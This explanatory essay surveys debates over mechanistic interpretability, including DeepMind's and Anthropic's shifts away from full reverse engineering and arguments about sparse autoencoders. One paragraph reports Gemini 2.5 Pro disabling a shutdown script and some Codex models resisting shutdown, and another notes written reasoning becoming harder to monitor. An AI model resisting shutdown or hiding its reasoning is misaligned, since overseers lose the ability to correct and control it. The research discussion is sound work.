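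In the same study, an AI system wrote a short description of each signal, and a judge model then tried to use it to distinguish texts with a strong signal from random ones. The judge did better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Beating chance is a low bar, which Franco and colleagues intended only to separate signal from noise. The success rate was lowest for the largest model, but three models from different families are too few to establish a trend.

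### How Google DeepMind changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping that they would make any activation readable. For the first half of the year, the team mostly tried to reduce the autoencoders' reconstruction error without using more features. Nanda later said in a talk that he hadn't learned much from this work, because nobody knew how useful an autoencoder with a given error would be.

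The team learned more by using the autoencoders for particular tasks. It had expected classifiers built from a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar text than ordinary probes do, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this was mostly false. One study did find that such classifiers were better at detecting personal information, though not when the text was all in English. The autoencoders also did poorly at making models unlearn information. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

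In March 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it was deprioritising sparse autoencoders. One copy of Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay says that DeepMind deprioritised mechanistic interpretability altogether, while the version on its publisher's site, AI Frontiers, correctly refers only to sparse autoencoders. The difference matters because the failure of one tool is much weaker evidence against the field than a decision to abandon the field would be.

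The results fit the hypothesis that a tool can be strong on one kind of task and weak on another, since sparse autoencoders were still good at finding things that researchers had not thought to look for. One such discovery, made by chance during research into why models make things up, concerned the same subject as the athlete study. Researchers found features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. Changing these features made models invent answers or refuse to answer simple questions. The researchers could read and control whether a model recognised a name without explaining how it looked up the facts.

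By December 2025, the team had given up full reverse engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons besides the disappointing autoencoders:

- Models now reason at length, use tools and act over many steps, so there is far more computation to explain.
- Self-repair makes the results of experiments on individual components hard to trust.
- Larger autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones had left as error, so the error is not just harmless interference.
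- Models designed to be easier to interpret show no sign of becoming cheap enough for the most capable systems.

The obstacles on this list would affect many tasks, so they justify a wider update than the failed lookup did. Overall, the team thinks networks contain some readable structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. It is willing to ignore the tail or limit the tail's effect. This is close to the 2023 proposal, except that the black box no longer has to consist of whole components, since a single layer could contain both readable structure and part of the tail.

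In a later review of the athlete study, Nanda still endorsed the original idea of studying facts and considered the move away from ambitious interpretability a useful conclusion. But he said that various other evidence had also led him to that conclusion, and that the project had taken much longer than it should have. He had also seen little work build on the study. The failure on one task seems to have been only part of the reason for the change of strategy.

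The team now advises researchers to drop a line of exploration if it shows no sign of progress after about two weeks. This would have saved months on the athlete study, but it also makes each failure weaker evidence that no mechanism exists, as the two-day attempt shows. Researchers who follow the advice should avoid describing an abandoned component as one that nobody can explain.

Some tasks don't require an explanation of the model's internals. DeepMind researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was working through maths problems. They read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. This fix did not fully carry over to other models, since the organisation Palisade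 later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

### How Anthropic changed course

Anthropic remained publicly optimistic for longer. In April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that several recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track towards an accurate "MRI" that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that he hoped for this within five to ten years.

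On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now prioritizes work it expects to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but says that translating activations into text is proving tractable.

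But several of the stated reasons are about need rather than difficulty. Developers have to investigate real cases of misbehaviour and catch problems during training and use. Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing. Besides the evidence from Claude, Lindsey cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

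A laboratory can shift its priorities to an urgent problem without becoming more pessimistic about its old goal of a complete explanation. The announcement is therefore weaker evidence that full understanding is out of reach than the change of direction alone might suggest.

The two laboratories' decisions also should not count as independent evidence. Both teams study large transformers with similar tools and follow each other's results, so they may have reached the same conclusion from much the same evidence. Some researchers at Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellowship programme have become more optimistic because their 2026 studies partly reversed the earlier failure to make sense of neurons.

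### The case against full reverse engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the goal itself is mistaken. They see neural networks as complex systems with a huge number of weak interactions, so they think researchers should look for patterns at a higher level. Meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule, and psychologists explain decisions without listing every neuron's contribution. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons.

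This is a good argument against trying to explain every weight, but a weak one against partial explanations. Leaving components as black boxes is one way of working at a higher level. Representation engineering also benefits from some knowledge of circuits, since two directions that both seem to represent "green" can have completely different effects on a model's output.

Their second argument is about size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up less than a kilobyte. If such a short explanation existed, they argue, the model could probably be made vastly simpler too. This is convincing for a whole model, because memorised facts alone set a minimum length for any complete description.

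People rarely need to hold the whole explanation of a model in mind at once. Engineers maintain programs with millions of lines of code by reading the part relevant to the problem. A short explanation of one behaviour doesn't imply that the whole model could be small, because the model does many other things. Training can also find a simple method that people haven't thought of, as it did with the MLP layer for modular addition.

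The third argument is harder to answer. A simplified explanation leaves out unusual cases, where the risks often are. One harmless example is the attention head whose simple rule for handling years failed after 1986. A researcher who treats a component as a black box has to accept this risk or limit it by testing. But the objection also applies to representation engineering, since a single direction for honesty simplifies a model far more than a circuit does.

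Hendrycks and Hiscott also list five disappointments from the field's record and conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". But a list of failures is as selective as a list of published successes, and these failures have different causes. One of the five is the saliency map, which is supposed to highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier. A 2020 study found that these maps barely changed when researchers set some of the classifier's layers to random values. This discredits the maps, but it is weak evidence about methods that intervene on a network and measure the effect.

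In 2021, researchers found that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence in one dataset and a different kind in another. The patterns reported in the recent neuron studies may also hold only for the datasets used.

The verdict on returns also dates from May 2025. Since then, a tool by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues has helped Anthropic audit a model before release, and Google has deployed probes to detect misuse. These successes show that studying a model's internals can be useful, but they don't support the case for full reverse engineering, because neither required it.

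### The case for continuing

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, within days of DeepMind's announcement. He compared less ambitious methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment reveals only a little, and the programmer can easily misunderstand what the program is doing. A debugger shows the program's state directly and can expose several mistaken assumptions at once. Gao expected mechanistic understanding to be most valuable for questions that a model's behaviour can't settle, such as whether it is hiding its aims.

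The best reply to this is DeepMind's experience with shutdown, where researchers solved the puzzle by reading the model's reasoning and changing a prompt. That reply has weakened as written reasoning has become less reliable. Anthropic has responded with better monitors of activations, but these still fall well short of a complete explanation.

Gao also argued that people need knowledge that will still apply to future systems, which may be very different from current ones. Someone who understands why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replies that it is hard to know in advance which findings will last, and that much existing work in the field doesn't transfer well anyway. For researchers who want lasting topics, the post suggests ones that have stayed relevant across many kinds of model, such as superposition.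 Less than a year later, Cammarata challenged superposition itself, which rather supports the post's point that it is hard to predict what will last.

Gao cited transformers trained with most of their weights set to zero as evidence of progress, because researchers had found much smaller circuits in them. This is evidence about whether a network can be made readable, but not directly about whether researchers can read one trained in the normal way. DeepMind's objection about cost also applies to this approach.

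The two sides also disagree about how to measure progress. DeepMind's team wants to judge ambitious work by what it achieves on practical tasks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability methods then have to compete with methods that need fewer resources and never look inside the model. It argues that research will survive by winning that competition, even if it produces little understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the two. It credits the pragmatic side with grounding its work in real behaviour but argues that both sides miss something important.

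The objection is strongest against tasks where only a better score counts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also accepts tasks that test understanding, such as predicting what an intervention will do. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, removing that direction should make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. An ambitious explanation can pass such a test without outperforming a method that takes less work.

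A commenter on DeepMind's post objected more broadly that asking researchers to justify a project by its expected benefits discourages the most important discoveries, since nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers in the field should follow their curiosity, and disagrees mainly about how many.

One team's decision to stop needn't mean that every team should. In the invented example, a new attempt after the failed lookup has only a 19% chance of success, which may be too low for a team with better options. But if five teams tried separate lookups, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 52%, assuming their attempts are independent once the quality of the tools is known. Teams that all use the same method are likely to fail for the same reason, so the case for continuing is stronger when they try different methods.
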